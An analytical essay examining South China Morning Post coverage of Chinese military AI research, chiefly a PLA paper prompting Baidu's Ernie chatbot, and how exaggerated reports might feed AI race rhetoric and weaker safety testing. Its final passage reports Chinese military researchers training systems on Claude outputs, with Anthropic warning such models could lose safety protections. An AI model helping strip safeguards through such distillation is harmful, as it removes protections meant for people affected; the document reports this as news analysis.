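The source was a December 2023 paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University, published in the journal that later carried the virtual commander paper. Zichen Wang translated long passages of Sun's paper in Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* and compared them with the SCMP's claims. Sun's team proposed a "situation awareness agent", software that would forecast how a battle might develop, and sketched its components for memory, planning, execution and evaluation. They called the proposal a preliminary idea and attempt, and did not describe a working agent.

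The researchers' "experiments" were three prompts. In the first, they gave Ernie a list of Libyan and American forces and asked how the Americans would attack. In the second, they asked how Libya should respond. In the third, they gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where several American and Arab units would go next.

The successful prediction looks much less impressive given the first prompt, in which the researchers listed the targets and told Ernie to assume that the Americans would destroy the air defences first and attack the main targets second. Ernie's answer followed that order. The researchers also asked for a reconnaissance route, but got a list of aircraft. The forces and targets match the American bombing of Libya in April 1986, not a war in 2011, so Ernie may have learned the history in training, as Wang's colleague Yuxuan Jia points out. The researchers found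 Ernie's answers too general and were happier with Spark's answer to the map. The SCMP said the military AI had created that map, but Wang found two published maps with the same arrows and lines.

Wang says the SCMP mistranslated the Chinese word behind its phrase about human involvement. But the word, 全自动, ordinarily means "fully automatic", so the SCMP's translation is defensible. The SCMP's error was to report what the researchers hoped to build as something they had already built.

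Wang goes too far in the other direction in concluding that there was no military AI at all. He is right about this paper, but in a critique at the end of the same post, Yuxuan Jia lists other papers by the team on software agents for war games. The team may well have had such an agent and not used it here. PLA researchers had also tried commercial chatbots on a military problem, which was modestly newsworthy.

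Baidu said on the Saturday that it had no partnership with the university and knew nothing of the project. On Monday 15 January its Hong Kong shares fell 11.5 per cent to HK$100.50, a loss of about HK$36 billion in market value, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army*. Baidu's New York shares had dropped 7 per cent on the Friday, so Hong Kong investors were partly catching up. The story was very probably the main cause, though nobody has separated its effect from that of other news.

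The original version said that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" with the chatbots, which would have implied that Baidu was cooperating. The newspaper first removed those words without explanation, as OODA Loop noted, and later added a correction acknowledging that there was no dedicated line. Wang gives two dates for the correction: 6:04 pm on Monday in his first post, and Tuesday afternoon in a review the following year. Monday is correct, because Goldstein (2024), in *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling*, described the correction at 7:32 am on Monday in New York (8:32 pm in Hong Kong). Wang published his criticism early on Tuesday, so it cannot have prompted the correction, though his later account might lead readers to think it did.

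The correction also did not fix the larger error, because the amended story still describes an existing military AI. The claim about human involvement had already spread to other outlets. iHLS's *China's New AI Model Predicts Movements on the Battlefield* repeated it from the website Interesting Engineering, which had relied on the SCMP's report of the paper.

### Nine stories in one review

Wang's 2025 review in Pekingnology covers nine SCMP science stories from the preceding year. He names no reporter and asks others not to name any, but he writes that a "tiny group" has most of the bylines. Chen's byline is on the story about an Nvidia computer module, and the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano credits him with the one about a water cannon. The authorship of the other seven is unconfirmed.

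Wang mainly complains that the SCMP presents early research as finished equipment. One story described a radar method that makes an F-22 stealth fighter 60,000 times more visible. The researchers had run computer simulations, and Wang could not find the F-22 mentioned in their paper. Another story suggested that signals from Starlink satellites could expose stealth aircraft. The researchers were trying to detect small, slow drones, and their simulation gave a maximum horizontal detection range of 77 metres for a drone at an altitude of 100 metres. A third story, about coatings for stealth fighters, was based on a four-page knitting-journal paper whose lead author was a master's student. The researchers also exaggerated, claiming that their fabric met the requirements for stealth.

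The review can't show how often the SCMP gets science wrong, because Wang picked stories he considered bad and did not count the good ones. Some readers may also distrust him because he used to work for Xinhua, China's state news agency. He says nobody asked or paid him to write the review, and he posted the Chinese papers so others could check his reading.

Two of the nine stories concern AI. In *Tech war*, in April 2024, Chen wrote that researchers had installed a cheap Nvidia module in an aircraft that flies faster than Mach 7. Their abstract describes something much more limited, a simplified mathematical model of a scramjet (an engine that burns fuel in a supersonic stream of air) run on the kind of controller that could go on board. Because the engine's control system needs answers almost instantly, the researchers divided the work between an ordinary processor and a graphics processor.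 This made the model more than 6.7 times faster, and every run took 25 milliseconds or less.

They cautioned that the model covered only the combustion chamber and that a real vehicle would need further work on the air intake and shock waves. Chen reported this, but not until the seventeenth paragraph. He also wrote that the calculations had previously taken seconds. A speed-up of 6.7 times implies that they had taken about a sixth of a second, so he was either using a different comparison or mistaken.

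The abstract doesn't mention AI. Nvidia sells the module for AI, but the researchers used it to solve equations about gas flow. The story raises a fair question about American export controls, which according to Chen did not cover the module, but it is very weak evidence of Chinese progress in military AI. The defence trade publisher Shephard Media nevertheless repeated the main claim in *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance*.

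The water cannon did use some AI. Researchers in Wuhan wanted to keep its jet on target while a ship rolls. Motion sensors measure the sway, and a statistical model compensates for it. A camera records where the water lands, and an algorithm called backpropagation uses the error to adjust the aim. Wang doubts this counts as AI, but backpropagation is the standard way of training neural networks, so the label "AI-controlled" is defensible. The SCMP's prediction that the cannon would "change the game" in the South China Sea is harder to defend. The researchers reported cutting the aiming error by more than 33 per cent, and Wang thinks they tested it on land, beside what looks like a small river. The EurAsian Times still concluded that Beijing appeared poised to strengthen its maritime claims.

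Specialists can repeat such errors too. The deep-sea cable cutter described earlier had cut a 60-millimetre cable in a water tank, not on the seabed. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, linked to the SCMP's story while discussing Chinese pressure on Taiwan (RSIS, 2025). A Lowy Institute scholar questioned whether the headline about resetting the world order fitted the technical facts of undersea cables, but still took the supposed unveiling as a message from Beijing. An analyst in Asia Times also took it as a message, and thought the aim of releasing the news through a major outlet such as the SCMP was deterrence.

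Another newsletter, China in Space, found the same problem in a story that wasn't based on a journal paper. In May 2025 the SCMP reported that China planned to arm its Tiangong space station with robots for self-defence. *Is China Really Arming Tiangong?* traced the claim to a 90-minute public science talk in which a researcher briefly speculated about the future. After the SCMP report, the Indian broadcaster WION accused China of violating the Outer Space Treaty.

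Neither Chen nor the SCMP is known to have replied to these criticisms, though a reply may exist. Before Wang wrote his review, the newspaper had corrected two of the stories he discusses: the Baidu story and one that wrongly treated a common method of encoding data as Huawei's own.

### What can be said for the reporting

Early research can reveal what a country is trying to do, and the US military studies it for that reason. *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* (Osborn, 2026), written for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, examines work at a university in Nanjing on neural networks that would help a missile dodge interceptors. Chen might well have covered the same research. Osborn makes clear that the scientists are proposing the technique, and that nobody outside China knows how well the missiles can already manoeuvre.

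American researchers also use the SCMP to find papers. CNA, a US defence research organisation (not the Singapore broadcaster), summarised an SCMP story about a Chinese satellite tracking an American aircraft carrier off Long Island. CNA named both the newspaper and the journal, so its readers could see that the claim came from a newspaper's account of a paper. Used this way, the stories help foreigners find research that few of them would otherwise see.

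Many of the stories also carry caveats. In July 2025 Chen called a microwave weapon "theoretically capable" of its advertised power, and in August he wrote that a jamming technique was "still at an early stage" and that its feasibility had been verified only on computers. In April 2026 he ran a headline in which a lead scientist denied that China's huge underwater drones were aimed at the US West Coast. But the exciting claims come first. In the jamming story, the phrase "groundbreaking innovation" appears before the caveat.

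PLA secrecy is a better defence, because it often leaves a reporter with one paper and nobody willing to discuss it. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), testimony to Congress's commission on China, describes China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy". Beijing has since tightened its control of military information online with new rules, which the Jamestown Foundation (2025) treats as part of a wider programme of internet regulation. After the Baidu story, readers in Hong Kong and Taiwan got an error message when they tried to open the paper, although it still loaded in mainland China.

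Reporters can fairly cite secrecy when they don't know whether the PLA ever built something, but not for the errors Wang found, because they had the papers. Anyone who read them closely could see that the Nvidia module was not in an aircraft and that a person had typed the prompts to Ernie. An outside engineer reading the papers could have caught most of the other errors in an hour.

### From a wrong story to a weaker safety rule

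People who worry about race rhetoric fear that exaggerated reports will convince officials that a rival is ahead, that those officials will press for weapons sooner, and that the hurry will lead to less testing and weaker safety rules. Some of these stories are exaggerated, but each of the feared effects needs separate evidence.

A false belief about a rival can affect weapons policy. In the late 1950s many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed by 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The belief in a Soviet lead came from intelligence estimates and politicians as well as the press, and American leaders had other reasons to want the missiles.

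There is little evidence that the SCMP's stories have a similar effect. Baidu's investors reacted within one trading day, but investors can sell shares quickly, and they have reason to sell if they merely expect others to. Officials who buy weapons take years to decide and have classified intelligence. The American security establishment is worried about falling behind in military AI, as CSET reported in 2024, but it has better reasons to worry, such as Xi's orders to the PLA, than newspaper stories. Chen may have added to the worry, but nobody has measured how much.

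In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argue that talk of a race is dangerous even when no race exists. Such talk encourages each side to see AI as a contest with a single winner, which makes cooperation harder and may start a real race, giving competitors a reason to cut corners on safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue from incentives and did not test whether particular headlines change what governments do.

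In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build a powerful AI. Each team can gain speed by giving up safety. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it has given up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. A team with a large lead can be careful and still win, but a close rival tempts it to take risks. In this model, a report that a rival has caught up would be dangerous whether it was true or false. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so more accurate journalism would not necessarily make a real race safer.

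Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he points out that AI made up less than 1 per cent of American defence spending, far from the rapid growth scholars usually mean by an arms race. He still thinks competition could push countries to field AI before testing it properly, and to speed up warfare until people can no longer control it. If he is right, fear of falling behind can cause harm even while AI budgets are small.

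*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) makes a similar point about AI in general. It argues that there is little evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help to bring one about. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, which seeks to remove regulations that slow AI development.

The later steps in the chain no longer look hypothetical. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, cut the staff of the office that oversees operational tests of weapons by about half, saying some of its work was redundant. In his January 2026 AI strategy, he tells the department to treat military AI as a race and asks staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its makers intend. Scharre, like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, feared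 something close to this trade of safety for speed.

No source links these decisions, or any other policy decision, to Chen's reporting. Hegseth said he cut the testing office for efficiency, and a government that wanted to move fast on AI could find plenty of reasons without the SCMP. Showing that the stories influenced policy would require evidence that an official who had intended to wait changed course because of one, or at least a policy document that cites one in support of a decision.

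Arms control may be more vulnerable to such errors than testing is. A diplomat who has read that PLA software already works "completely free of human involvement" has a reason to doubt China's sincerity when it promises human control. The Baidu story could create that distrust without anyone speeding up a weapons programme. This effect, too, is only plausible, and no diplomat seems to have cited the story.

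### The cost of disbelief

Readers who discover these errors may start to dismiss everything the SCMP reports about Chinese weapons, which would also be a mistake. Wang notes that only 3.9 per cent of Chinese universities' invention patents reached industrial use, according to a 2022 government survey. That is a good reason to doubt any single paper, but with thousands of teams at work, even a low success rate can produce some useful weapons. A reader who always predicts failure will miss them. The large uncrewed submarines that Chen described in 2018 did eventually appear.

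Readers of the Baidu story could easily have misread Wang's rebuttal as evidence that the PLA had no serious interest in commercial language models. Within two years the PLA was asking suppliers for systems built on DeepSeek's models, as CSET and Reuters found. A later Reuters review, published in The Citizen as *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, describes Chinese researchers training their own systems on the outputs of American models, for purposes ranging from monitoring social media to battlefield systems. A team at North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for software that sorts text.

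Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it warned that models trained in this way could lose the original's safety protections. Sun's team had needed only the public version of Ernie, so neither Baidu's denial of any partnership nor the SCMP's correction ruled out military use of the chatbot.
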